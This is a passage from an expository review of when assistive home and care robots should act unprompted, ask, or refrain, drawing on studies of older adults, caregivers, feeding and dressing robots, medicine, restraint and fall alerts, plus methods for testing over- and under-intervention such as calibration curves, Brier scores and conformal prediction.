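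After the demonstrations, they preferred a robot for chores, handling objects and managing information, but a person for personal care and leisure. They were told to assume that the robot and the person were equally skilled, so their reluctance about personal care was probably more than a worry that the robot would be clumsy. Improving the robot's grip might therefore not be enough to make them welcome its help with personal care.

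For 18 of the 58 tasks, participants had become significantly more open to a robot. Chance alone would produce about three such changes, so most were probably real. Yet when interviewers asked directly, people said their opinions had not changed much. If two and a half hours can shift answers that far without people noticing, a survey of people who have never spent time with a robot is a poor guide to what they will want after a year with one.

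Eight of the 12 interviewees wanted the robot to bring the medicine bottle rather than individual pills, partly because that seemed less prone to error. One said their preference could change if the robot were some day "thinking more clearly than I". Bringing the bottle saves the person a walk but leaves them in charge of the dose, so a misread cue does less harm.

Participants worried more about damage to their homes than about being hurt. Beer and colleagues were concerned by this overconfidence and suspected it arose because they had told participants they could stop the robot at any time. Favourable answers after a supervised demonstration do not show that people understand the risk of living with the robot.

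Older people who evaluated RoboCare, an Italian prototype home with sensors and a robot, found help on demand particularly useful when their safety was at stake, and less useful in other situations. This suggests that safety features should include an easy way to summon the robot as well as automatic detection. The finding only compares situations in which people might call for help, so it does not establish that they would rather call than have the robot notice a fall, which may leave them unable to call.

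*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) helps explain why people can want both more help and more control. It separates four kinds of autonomy: making one's own decisions, reaching one's own goals, controlling the technology, and managing its effects on other people. A robot that brings water without being asked may help someone reach the goal of staying healthy while deciding for them when to drink, so a single question about whether it increases their autonomy would not capture both effects.

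An reviews earlier findings, mostly on conversational assistants, and offers no new data. Many older people preferred assistants that responded only when asked. Some liked unprompted exercise reminders if they could switch them off. As with the newspaper and the empty bottle in Kraus's videos, whether people wanted unprompted help depended on the service.

### When someone else answers for the person

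Interviews in care homes add the views of staff and relatives, who often have a say in what a robot may do. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked 23 people about a planned robot that would remind nursing-home residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. Only five were residents, and the others were caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders.

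All the groups agreed that a resident's decision to refuse therapy should come before the benefit of going. One relative said that the robot "should motivate but not decide". But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade residents before accepting a refusal, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. If a resident agrees only after the robot has asked three times, the yes is weak evidence that they want to go. Staff also wanted the robot to tell them about refusals, so a resident who refused the robot might then have to refuse a person too.

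The agreement did not extend to cases where residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone. A caregiver argued that some residents cannot judge the danger and that in this case "safety comes first". Two residents had other reasons for going alone. One did not want to tell the robot where to go, and the other did not want to burden it, which is also a reason people refuse help from other people.

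Residents also differed over smaller matters. One was satisfied if the robot knocked and explained itself on entering the room, while another insisted that it ask permission. A study of five residents cannot show how common either view is, but it does show that a single rule for the whole building would offend at least one resident.

What caregivers want can also depend on their own duties. Zhong and Schmiedel cite research on a camera that would detect falls in an older person's bathroom. When the person asked for the filming to stop, both medical staff and caregivers considered the person's interests, but medical staff were inclined to respect the request, while caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job.

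The same problem arises at home. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) reports interviews with family caregivers and professionals. One participant said that a robot should know whether a person "likes being told or asked". That is good advice, but a caregiver's answer may not match the patient's. Another imagined a robot that could get someone back to bed at night without disturbing the caregiver. That would relieve the caregiver, but the person may have got up to use the toilet.

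Ten interviewees wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in certain cases of disorientation, and seven thought that the caregiver's tolerance strongly affects whether a family keeps using such a system. An alert to a caregiver can itself be a false intervention. If missing a dangerous attempt to get up does 19 times as much harm as waking the caregiver for nothing, the formula for acting without asking gives a threshold of 0.05, and at that threshold 19 alarms in 20 are needless. A caregiver who gets up for all of them may soon switch the system off.

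### How people react to unwanted help from one another

People have much more experience of unwanted help from other people than from robots. The review *Another Side to Caregiving* reports that as many as two thirds of physically impaired older adults who need help with everyday activities, such as dressing or climbing stairs, react negatively to some of the help they get. This figure counts anyone with at least one bad experience, so it does not measure how much of the help was unwanted.

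Research in workplaces suggests why such help bothers people. In *When help is not wanted*, Schulz, Fay and colleagues (2024) surveyed German employees about unwanted help offered by colleagues and supervisors. Employees who reported more unwanted help also reported more frustration of their needs to feel competent and to decide for themselves. In a second survey, 165 employees answered twice, two weeks apart. Frustration of the need to decide for themselves went with more brooding about work after hours at the later date, and that brooding went with more difficulty switching off. Frustration of the need to feel competent was not linked to brooding in this way.

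*Unwanted help is frustrating, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that in the first survey, of 279 employees, unwanted help was linked to frustration even after accounting for how rudely the help was given. If the same is true of robots, unwanted help can still frustrate people when the robot speaks gently and moves carefully. But the surveys cannot establish cause and effect, because people who already feel frustrated may be quicker to see help as unwanted. The researchers also did not record whether people had accepted the help.

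Schulz and colleagues asked about *offers*, which leave the decision with the person, unlike the unprompted action that the guitarist in the smart-home flat objected to. But an offer can still imply that the person cannot manage alone, which seems to be what the man with the shoe reminder disliked. In the decision models, the burden of asking, q, should therefore include this implication as well as the interruption. This burden may be highest for people who are working hardest to stay independent, and a robot that asks them about every difficulty could do harm even if it never acts without their consent.

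Refusing an offer takes effort too. In *Thanks, but no thanks*, Floyd and Ray asked 503 people to describe support they had been offered but did not want. Declining it meant protecting the feelings of the person offering. People might find it easier to refuse a robot, which has no feelings to protect, and the child who told Temi to shut up evidently did. But one resident's reluctance to burden the robot suggests that others will treat it more like a person. If they could say no quickly without giving a reason, for example by pressing a button or waving, both their refusals and their acceptances would be easier to trust.

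## Which physical actions a home or care robot should take unprompted

A quick way to say no protects people only if the robot gives them time to use it and can still stop or reverse what it has started. That is easy with a glass of water on a table and impossible with a swallowed pill. Five questions help to decide whether an indirect cue is enough for a robot to start an action:

1. Can someone undo it?
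2. Does it touch the person's body?
3. Does it touch their belongings?
4. Is there time to ask?
5. Has the person already given permission?

A misread cue does more harm when the action is irreversible or involves the person's body or belongings. An action that would otherwise be an overreach can be acceptable with permission.

The table gives a default for each of eleven actions, for an adult who has given no standing permission. "Announce" means the robot says what it is about to do, pauses, and goes ahead unless the person objects. "Ask" means it waits for a yes. The defaults are judgements, and the last column shows how much evidence supports them.

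| Action | Default | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or moving aside | Act | A needless stop usually costs only time | Moderate: replayed recordings and laboratory trials |
| Approaching and staying near | Announce | The robot can back away, but it may startle or intrude | Weak: a café, staged recordings and one design team |
| Placing an object within reach | Act, for everyday objects | The person can ignore it | Moderate at a shared table, weak at home |
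| Tidying away | Ask | The person may still want the object, or be unable to find it | Moderate: videos and simulations |
| Switching off a stove | Announce; act at once if something is burning | Turning it back on is easy | Weak: one adapted flat |
| Handing over | Announce | The person decides whether to take the object | Weak: mainly recordings of human helpers |
| Steadying a person | Ask, except during a fall | Unexpected contact can injure or frighten | None for unprompted contact |
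| Feeding and dressing | Ask before starting, then follow agreed cues | The robot works close to the face and body | Moderate for feeding, weak for dressing |
| Giving medicine | Ask, then bring the container | Nobody can undo a swallowed dose | Weak: interviews |
| Blocking a door or restraining | Never | It takes away the person's liberty | Ethical argument and focus groups, no trials |
| Calling for help | Announce; call at once if the person does not respond | Delay can be dangerous, but so many calls are needless | Weak: surveys and an invented case |

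### Four ways to make an unprompted action safer

Standing permission works best when it names one action and the situation it applies to. Permission to take someone's arm on the stairs, for example, does not cover the bathroom. Draper and Sorell (2014), in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, suggest an agreement between an older person and those who install the robot in their home, covering the robot as a whole. They wrote for ACCOMPANY, a European care-robot project that presented hypothetical cases to focus groups of older people and carers. Many participants thought that holding people to an agreement they had willingly made did not undermine their autonomy, and some thought it reasonable to expect people to cooperate with a robot they had accepted.

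That seems right for the terms of a loan, such as giving back a robot that nobody uses, but it cannot apply to touch. Someone who agreed in March to let a robot take their arm must be able to refuse in April, without giving a reason or losing the robot's other services. People cannot always foresee what they are agreeing to, as the man with the shoe reminders found.

Pausing for objections protects people less than asking a question, because the robot treats silence as agreement. A silent person may be asleep or hard of hearing, or may need ten seconds to find the words. If only half of the people who don't want an action object in time, the pause prevents half of the harm from unwanted actions. The robot should base the length of the pause on how quickly the person usually answers, and use pauses only for actions that would do little harm if the person hadn't agreed to them.

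An action is easy to undo only if the person knows it happened. A robot that moves a pair of glasses should say where it put them, remember where they were, and put them back when told to, although returning them does not undo any fright it caused. It should not rely on someone with dementia to remember what it said.

The fourth safeguard, giving the least help that works, comes from occupational therapy. Therapists use the Performance Assessment of Self-care Skills (PASS) manual to judge how much help someone needs with everyday tasks. It defines nine levels of assistance, from verbal support to complete assistance, and the therapist helps only when the person needs it to make progress. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*, propose that robots do the same, because people who get more help than they need may come to depend on it.

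If someone is struggling to put on a jacket, the robot could first tell them they are nearly there, then ask about the other sleeve, then suggest starting with the left arm, then point to the sleeve. It would offer to hold the jacket only if all this failed, and to dress the person completely only as a last resort.

The smallest amount of help a robot can give is not always enough. In Wilson and Tickle-Degnen's example, a person sorting pills into a grid puts one in the wrong place. They may notice the mistake themselves if the robot stays silent, but if it says only that there is a mistake somewhere, they may feel lost and stop caring whether they finish correctly.

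Wilson (2022), in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, describes software that chooses among four kinds of help based on the manual: encouragement, hints, direct instructions and gestures. The software uses a person's speech and gaze to estimate how much help they need. The scale goes from someone absorbed in the task, whom the robot should not interrupt, to someone who turns to the robot for information. Wilson reports no trial of whether this protects people's autonomy, and calls the lack of a way to judge that a major gap.

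Graded help is too slow for a fall, and it does not justify withholding help that a competent adult asks for. In one ACCOMPANY case, 78-year-old Marie has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves around, but she has the robot fetch her water because walking is uncomfortable. Her nurse would rather she walked to the kitchen with the robot and let it carry the drink back. The robot can suggest this, but if Marie still asks for water, it should bring it. The focus groups generally opposed a robot that refused the wishes of someone with mental capacity. But the robot should not bring water every time she glances at the kitchen, because that would take away a reason to get up that she had not chosen to give up.

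### Moving aside, coming closer and moving objects

A robot needs almost no permission to stop or get out of the way, unless someone is relying on it for support. An unsteady person may hold on to any solid object, so a robot that detects a hand on its frame should stay still instead of moving aside.

A robot can also easily back away after approaching someone, but the person experiences the approach before they can object. Wilson describes a robot guide's design team, which included people with visual impairments. The team rejected the idea that the robot should approach anyone it thought needed guidance, because they wanted to decide whether and when to have help. People who cannot see a robot coming have the most reason to dislike a silent approach, so the robot should speak before it moves.

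A robot should wait for permission before entering a bedroom or bathroom, not just announce itself. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, suggest that an older person might prefer the robot to do the equivalent of knocking and waiting for an invitation. But after a crash or a cry from inside, the robot should say that it is coming and go in if nobody answers.

Placing an everyday object within reach leaves the person free to ignore it. The best evidence that people welcome this comes from the tray experiment, where the robot had information on how the finished tray should look. At home, a robot should put the object where the person can see it, away from the table's edge and the path they will walk. It should ask before moving keys, hearing aids or reading glasses, even to bring them closer.

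The same is true of tidying, where a mistake can also restrict someone's movement. In another ACCOMPANY case, the daughters-in-law of 75-year-old Louis take away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. A robot that tidied the sticks into a cupboard would have the same effect by accident. Asking about every cup would soon get tiresome, but standing permission can cover routine items, such as breakfast dishes and the empty bottles that most viewers let Kraus's robot throw away.

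A robot should act on the hazard rather than the person whenever it can. If a stove has been on too long, turning the knob removes the danger from the stove without touching or blocking anyone. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss robots that act on the person instead, by taking matches out of someone's hands or getting between them and a gas stovetop. Orpwood and colleagues (2008) chose to act on the hazard in a smart flat for a man with dementia. The cooker and taps turned off automatically if he left them on for some time, but he could override this.

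One man's flat provides little evidence, but the override is worth copying. People may leave stock to simmer for hours, so a robot that finds an unattended pot should announce what it is about to do and wait for a reply. If the person turns the stove back on, the robot should leave it on unless something changes. Flames or an empty, smoking pan justify switching the stove off at once.

Handing something over lets the person make the final decision about whether to take it, provided that the robot stops at arm's length and holds the object until the person pulls. Kevin held out his papers in much the same way. If the object is a hot drink, or the person has a tremor or a weak grip, the robot should put it on a table instead.

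### Steadying a person

No robot in the trials described so far took hold of someone who had not agreed to contact. The earlier example values for catching a fall assume that the catch works. A robot that grabs a falling person badly could dislocate their shoulder or fall on top of them, so it should catch people only after tests show that it can do so safely, and it should never catch someone who has refused this help in advance.

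Offering a person something to hold would usually be safer than taking hold of them. When someone starts to stand up, the robot could move beside them, lock its wheels, say that it is there and offer a handle at hip height. The person would then decide whether to take the handle and how hard to grip it. If the robot had misread the movement, it would have been near them for a few seconds without touching them. The robot would have to be heavy and stable enough not to tip, which many light home robots may not be.

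### Feeding and dressing

Most studies of bodily care begin after the person has agreed to it, so they show how much a robot should decide during a meal or while dressing someone, but not whether it should start.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues had a robot arm feed pieces of fruit with a fork to ten people aged 28 to 57 with mobility impairments. In the mode with the least autonomy, the person chose how the fork pierced the fruit, when it approached, and at what angle it brought the fruit to their mouth. In three other modes, the robot took over one of these decisions. Participants' ratings showed no significant preference between the modes, and neither did those of eight more people with mobility impairments who watched videos. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real preference.

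Participants' views also varied around that average. The six with greater mobility limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the four with lesser ones. One participant with quadriplegia wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. Another thought the autonomous mode was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed after a failure. A designer could satisfy both participants by making each decision a separate setting.

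Participants said they would accept, in return for more autonomy, failures to pick up food about 30% of the time and failures to bring it to the mouth about 25% of the time. The errors they had seen were deliberate and harmless, and the robot recovered from them after one attempt. The robot also stopped at any contact on its way to the face, and an operator sat beside it, so the 25% figure does not measure how often people would accept a fork hitting their gums.

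Full manual control can be exhausting. One participant had a robot arm without autonomous features and estimated that feeding himself one piece of fruit with it would take about 45 minutes, whereas the study's trials averaged 1.5 minutes. Yet *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which people with disabilities wanted to control an assistive robot manually even though it took more effort. Their satisfaction hardly depended on performance when they were in control, but dropped sharply when the robot made errors while acting autonomously. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a robot should first take over the decisions it rarely gets wrong.

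Even in Bhattacharjee's fully autonomous mode, the robot did not start a meal unprompted. The person could choose each piece of fruit, and the robot then waited for them to open their mouth, a cue that caregivers had told the researchers they use. An open mouth is close to a deliberate signal when someone has just asked for a strawberry, but at other times it may be a yawn or the start of a sentence. That ambiguity may explain why, during social meals, users in *NRI Collaborative Research Robot Assisted Feeding* preferred a robot that had learned when to offer a bite over one that waited for an open mouth or kept to fixed intervals.

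Bhattacharjee's participants also rated voice control higher when eating alone and a screen interface higher when eating with someone else. A feeding robot should therefore let people refuse a bite silently as well as by voice.

In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?*, Canal, Torras and Alenyà (2021) tested whether people can tell when a robot is following their wishes. A robot offered thirty healthy adults aged 20 to 39 an empty spoon, put a shoe on them and helped them into a jacket, doing each task twice. Participants first chose how fast the robot should move and how much it should speak, and stated one preference or limitation specific to the task. They correctly identified whether the robot had followed their choices in the first run, the second or neither in 72% of cases, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

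Participants also rated whether the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The average rating was 4.02 out of 5 when the robot had used them in one of the two runs, and 3.27 when it had used them in neither. In the second case participants had nothing to compare, so the gap is weak evidence that following preferences makes care more pleasant.

Canal's planner weighs each preference against other goals, so the robot may speak to someone who chose silence, for example to explain that it will hold the spoon still and let them come to it. That is sensible for speech, but a robot must not weigh "don't put the spoon in my mouth" against other goals.

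The researchers chose healthy participants because they thought the technology was not ready for people who depend on care, and that a trial in a care home could cause stress or raise false hopes. They argue that if people who can react in time reject such a robot, dependent people probably would too. But if healthy people accept the robot, that doesn't show dependent people would, because someone may accept a robot arm near their face only because they know they can duck.

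People who can't move away must be able to change what the robot does during contact. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this with 18 people aged 74 to 90. A robot scratched their forearm, fed them apple sauce and wiped their arm with a dry washcloth. A language model turned remarks such as "go slower near my arm" into changes in position, speed or force.

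Each of the 18 participants tried three versions of the robot. One changed its movements and replied aloud, one changed its movements silently, and one paused but changed nothing. People felt significantly more in control with either of the first two than with the third. The spoken replies didn't significantly change how in control they felt, but made them more confident that the robot had understood and better able to tell what had changed. All of them preferred the version that replied.

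The replies mattered most when a remark was unclear. If someone said "this doesn't feel good", the silent version paused and then carried on, while the speaking version asked what they wanted. It asked such questions after 17% of remarks, and all the participants who commented on them were positive. Participants disagreed about spoken confirmations, which one person expected to become annoying over time.

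In the washcloth task, people rated success highly even with the robot that ignored them, and not significantly lower than with the one that adjusted. Some said they felt changes in force that never happened. So a person may believe they have made a robot press more lightly when they have not. The robot should measure its own force and tell the person if it cannot do what they asked.

The system also paused only after the person had finished speaking, so at its top speed of 10 centimetres a second, it could move 20 centimetres during a two-second complaint. This delay would matter more if the robot had started the contact unprompted. A care robot should stop at the first word and then work out what the person meant.

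### Giving medicine

The robot should remind the person about their medicine and, if they say yes, bring the container rather than individual pills, as most of the older people interviewed after the PR2 demonstrations preferred. It should never respond to a cue by putting a pill in someone's mouth or mixing one into their food. A grimace may mean the person needs a painkiller, but it may also be a side effect of the last dose.

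If someone reaches for a second dose, the robot should say that it has recorded an earlier one and offer to call a pharmacist or caregiver. It should not take the bottle away, because that would be a form of restraint and its record may be wrong. People who cannot manage their own medicine need a professional to set up an arrangement with them, rather than relying on the robot to improvise.

### Preventing harm against a person's will

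Sharkey and Sharkey find it hard to deny that a robot should stop a child or an older person from walking into heavy traffic. If a human were controlling the robot, they argue, failing to use it would be irresponsible. They have doubts about a robot that decides for itself what is dangerous. They warn of "a slippery slope toward authoritarian robotics", in which a robot allowed to take matches from someone's hand might also take a bottle of alcohol from a person who could get drunk and fall.

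The right response to a cue also depends on who gives it. If an older person opens a drawer full of kitchen knives, Sharkey and Sharkey think it would be wrong for a carer to spring on and restrain them. But restraint may be appropriate or even obligatory if the person has been diagnosed with severe suicidal tendencies. If the person has dementia but is well enough to live at home, even a warning could be inappropriate and irritating.

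Their argument is partly technical. In 2012, robots could follow rules but were poor at understanding social context and predicting intentions. Vision-language models have weakened that objection but, as the café study showed, have not removed it. The argument is also partly legal, and better perception does not resolve the legal part. Carers who want to restrict someone's liberty have to use legal procedures. If a robot kept a person indoors without those procedures, that could amount to imprisonment without trial.

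Draper and Sorell put autonomy ahead of safety and other values for older people who have mental capacity, meaning enough cognitive function to make decisions. Such people are free to make irrational choices within the law, like any other adult, and Draper and Sorell object to overriding them even when the danger is real. If Louis understands the risk and wants to walk on an icy path, the robot may warn him but must not block the door.

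The robot should also give the warning only once, with a reason. Draper and Sorell distinguish persuasion, which changes someone's mind, from coercion, which forces them to act against their wishes. A robot can repeat a warning indefinitely, so it can wear a person down without persuading them.

*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* describes 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. According to Draper and Sorell, participants wanted carers and robots to respect the wishes of people with capacity, but did not always put autonomy ahead of safety. They also seemed to accept subterfuge as a way to persuade people, although moral philosophers usually hold that deliberate deception undermines autonomy. The groups' views are therefore not a sufficient guide to what a robot should do.

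The case for intervening is much stronger when someone lacks capacity. A person with advanced dementia who walks towards a busy road in their nightclothes may not understand the danger, so stopping them need not override an informed choice. Letting them continue could be neglect. Draper and Sorell accept that coercion does not wrong people without capacity in the same way, but add that force can still hurt and distress them, and make them afraid of services meant to help them.

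A robot cannot judge capacity well from an indirect cue. Someone who has just woken up may look confused but be fully competent, and a person with dementia may be able to decide to sit in the garden. False alarms are also a problem. If a man goes out three times a day and one outing a month is dangerous, a detector with the same error rates as the earlier one for unsteady rises would block about five safe outings for every dangerous one it stopped. It might also block him from escaping a fire.

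A robot should therefore never decide on its own to restrain someone. People with the legal authority should decide in advance whether and how anyone may stop that person from leaving. Other measures can be tried first, as in the smart flat. If the man approached the front door at night, a recording of his daughter's voice encouraged him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted staff, who could go after him.

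When someone is about to step in front of a car, there is no time for any procedure, and a passer-by would be right to grab them. A robot might be justified in doing the same if tests showed that it could reliably recognise the situation and hold a person without injuring them. Until then, it should shout a warning and call for help.

### Calling for help

A robot can call someone without touching the person it cares for or their belongings, but it can't take back what the call reveals. Louis falls about once a week and can usually get up with his robot's help. Then he lies on the floor for several hours and develops a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls, but he doesn't want them rushing over every time.

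Draper and Sorell's priority for autonomy favours Louis, but the two sides disagree less than it seems. Louis objects to alerts about falls he can recover from, but he need not object to being rescued when he is stuck. The robot could ask if he is hurt and offer to help him up. It would call his family if he asked, if he did not answer, or if he was still on the floor after a time he had chosen, such as 15 minutes. This standing permission with a time limit would have prevented the hours on the floor and spared his family most of the weekly alarms.

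If the person has made no such arrangement, the robot should announce that it is about to call so they can cancel. If they do not respond after a fall, it should call immediately. As with the pill bottle, it should report only what it has detected, such as a man on the floor who has not replied.

### What safety standards cover

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (ISO 13482) covers robots in personal and commercial use. The first edition dates from 2014, and its replacement was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists the draft as related to the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive and its 2023 Machinery Regulation.

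The draft bases its safety requirements partly on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. But contact can be safe even when the person hasn't permitted it. For example, a robot could keep its grip within any safe limit on force while holding someone who has told it to let go.

The draft also excludes medical uses, although the same robot arm might fetch a cup and support a patient's exercises. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021), in *On Healthcare Robots*, found that such machines often fall between medical-device rules and non-medical standards like ISO 13482. They warned that unclear categories could lead people to repurpose robots without appropriate safeguards.

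There is even less guidance on using robots in care. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and concluded that nobody had developed relevant standards for social robots in care settings. A family or care home that wants to limit what its robot does unprompted should therefore write down those limits before the robot arrives and check that its settings can enforce them.

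## How to test whether a robot intervenes too much or too little

Once a household has decided what its robot may do unprompted, someone has to check how well the robot judges when to act. A test must count both false interventions and missed needs, since reducing one usually increases the other. Testing should start with recordings and staged scenes, where mistakes are harmless, and then move into people's homes one kind of action at a time.

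### Deciding who judges whether help was wanted

Every later figure depends on what counts as wanted help. The person can accept or refuse the help at the time, the person can judge it that evening, or an observer can judge it from video. These judgements can conflict. Dustin accepted a drink he had probably not been looking for, and the woman in the smart-home flat declined an offer of a kind she later said she would welcome. An observer would have seen only the acceptance or the refusal.

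None of the tests described so far had the same moments judged in all three ways, so testers should measure the agreement themselves. Raw agreement is misleading when needs are rare. Suppose two judges each mark 10 of 100 clips as showing a person who wanted help, but have only five of those clips in common. They agree on 90 clips, but if each had picked ten at random, they would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In this example it is only 0.44.

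The person being helped should decide whether an intervention was false. If the robot fetched a glass, asking them that evening is probably enough. Touch should count as wanted only if the person agreed to it at the time and still approves later. Observers are more useful for finding missed needs, since people may not notice help that never came. If someone cannot answer reliably, a caregiver who knows them can judge, but testers should report those judgements separately because caregivers have interests of their own.

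Testers should also score the person's first answer to each offer, because a robot that keeps repeating its offers could raise its acceptance rate without getting any better at recognising needs. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot that asked for help rather than offering it negotiated with people about who would do each step of a household task. People agreed to 55% of its requests at first and 86% after negotiation.

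### Pairing scenes that contain the same cue

If every scene in a test involves a real need, a robot can pass by acting on every cue. Each scene should therefore be paired with one in which the same cue appears but nobody wants help. For example, a person says "it's cold in here" on the sofa in one scene, and says it on the phone while describing a cellar in the other. In another pair, a person rises unsteadily from a chair in the first scene and sways in the same way to music in the second. The robot should pass a pair only if it responds correctly to both scenes, so that a robot that always acts or never acts scores zero.

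*ProAct* (2026) includes a small test built on this principle. The system should act in 30 of its 40 scripted cases. The other ten are "negative traps", which the researchers made by changing the context of some of the 30 just enough that the system should stay silent. Ten traps are too few to establish much, because a system that wrongly acted in a quarter of all such traps would still have about a 6% chance of staying silent in all ten.

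Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, measured how much harder it is for a robot to leave things alone than to help. Their robot arm compares pictures of a table before and after a person moves something, and a vision-language model decides whether to help. For example, if the person puts down a peeler, the robot should move the potato to the cutting board. In 120 cases with one clearly helpful action, the robot responded appropriately 95% of the time, counting cases in which it asked a useful question first.

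The researchers then used the same objects in 60 cases where only waiting was right, such as when the person put down a scoop that suited none of the objects. The robot still picked something up in 14 of them (23%), although its instructions said it could be correct to conclude that no action was possible. The rate rose to 40% when the robot also received a broad request, such as to help with whatever the person was about to do, and to 50% when the request was specific. A request seems to make the model look for something to do even when nothing suitable is available.

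The system's design may have contributed to these errors. To save time, it cuts the model's reasoning short once the model has settled on the same object three times in a row, and after that the model can no longer choose to wait. A designer who copies this shortcut should still let the model choose to wait at any point before the arm moves.

Liu and colleagues also included 90 cases in which either helping or waiting was acceptable. This category is useful because forcing judges to label every moment as a need or a non-need creates disagreements unrelated to the robot. But accepting both answers can hide large differences in how often systems act. The three versions of the system scored between 80% and 83% on these cases, but the least active version picked something up in 46% of them and the most active in 73%. Testers should therefore report how often the robot acted when help was optional,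 as well as how often its choice was acceptable.

### Long stretches in which nobody needs anything

Even in paired scenes, needs are far more common than in an ordinary day. A robot that decides every 10 seconds whether to step in makes 5,760 decisions in 16 hours. Suppose the person wants help at 20 of those moments, and the robot detects 90% of these needs and falsely triggers at 1% of the other moments.

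| | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot steps in | 18 | about 57 | about 75 |
| Robot does nothing | 2 | about 5,683 | about 5,685 |
| Total | 20 | 5,740 | 5,760 |

The robot helps 18 times and intrudes about 57 times, so only about 24% of its interventions are wanted. Its overall accuracy is 99.0%, but a robot that never intervened would score 99.7%.

Better detection would hardly help, since catching all 20 needs would raise the share of interventions that are wanted only to 26%. With detection still at 90%, the designer would have to cut the false-trigger rate from 1% to about 0.3% for half of the interventions to be wanted, and to about 0.035%, or two false triggers a day, for nine in ten to be wanted.

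The 57 false triggers amount to 0.06 a minute, which is low by current standards. ProAgent, the video-monitoring system described earlier, made 0.18 unmatched responses a minute when given only a general role. Other models that Yang and colleagues tested in that role responded outside the marked periods much more often: 0.82 times a minute for Gemini, 1.32 for GPT-6 and 19.48 for the small open model MiniCPM-V-4.6. However, those videos were more eventful than most of a day at home.

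Missed needs are harder to count because they leave no entry in the robot's log. In the example, the robot misses two needs in about 5,685 silent moments, so a tester reviewing them at random would have to watch more than 2,800 for each missed need found. Testers can search more efficiently by reviewing silent moments after which the person asked for the help, searched for something, struggled with a task or called someone else. A short evening diary can catch needs that left no visible sign.

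### Calibration curves and the Brier score

The action threshold is a probability, so it works only if the robot's confidence is accurate. A tester can check this by grouping the robot's actions by confidence level and calculating what percentage of the actions in each group people wanted. The figures below are invented.

| Robot's confidence | Actions | Wanted | Share wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 52% |
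| 70% | 150 | 99 | 66% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

A calibration curve plots the last column against the first. A perfectly calibrated robot's curve follows the diagonal. Here the curve falls below the diagonal as confidence rises, so the robot is overconfident when it is most likely to act without asking. Chance does not explain the gap at 90%, because the sampling error with 200 actions is about six percentage points either way.

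The Brier score summarises such errors in one number. For each action, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 if the person wanted it, 0 if not) from the robot's stated probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. For the 200 actions at 90% confidence, it is

(150 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.9²) / 200 = 0.21

If the robot had given 75% as its confidence, the score would have been 0.1875. Reporting a different confidence for all 200 actions cannot remove the remaining error, because the robot cannot tell the 150 wanted actions from the 50 unwanted ones.

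Testers should compare a robot's Brier score for a whole day with the score of a robot that always predicts the average rate of need. If 20 of the day's 5,760 decisions involve a need, a robot that always gave a probability of zero would score 0.0035, which is close to a perfect score of zero even though the robot would miss every need. Testers should also report the scores separately for moments when the robot acted.

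The overconfidence at 90% matters little for fetching a glass. With the example values used earlier, when 75% of people want the glass, fetching it without asking scores 7 and asking first scores 6.5, so the robot is still right to fetch it. But taking someone's arm without asking is a mistake even if the 90% is accurate, because the threshold for doing so is 99%. At the true rate of 75%, 50 of every 200 people the robot gripped would not have wanted it, and the average score would be −17.5 instead of the −1 expected at 90%. Once a designer corrects the robot's 90% to 75%, it would never be confident enough to take an arm without asking.

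Yu and colleagues used a real robot to check a similar estimate, the probability that the person would agree to help the robot. Across 33 estimates from six sessions, the average error was 0.11, measured against the share of requests that the person had accepted so far in the session. Comparing each estimate with the person's next response would have been a stricter test, because the robot has to act before it knows the answer.

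### Conformal prediction and when to ask

A robot can also use a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when it is uncertain enough to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first to apply it to robots that plan with a language model. Their system, KnowNo, works in five steps:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model rates its confidence in each.
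2. Before the robot is used, researchers collect about 400 example situations and label the right option in each. For every example, they calculate a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option.
3. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off. For 85% success, the basic method takes the 341st smallest of 400 scores.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, it keeps all options rated 0.2 or higher.
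5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

The options kept then include the right one at least 85% of the time, even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate. A robot with a worse model keeps more options and so asks more questions. The researchers made the cut-off slightly stricter so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the particular examples they had collected.

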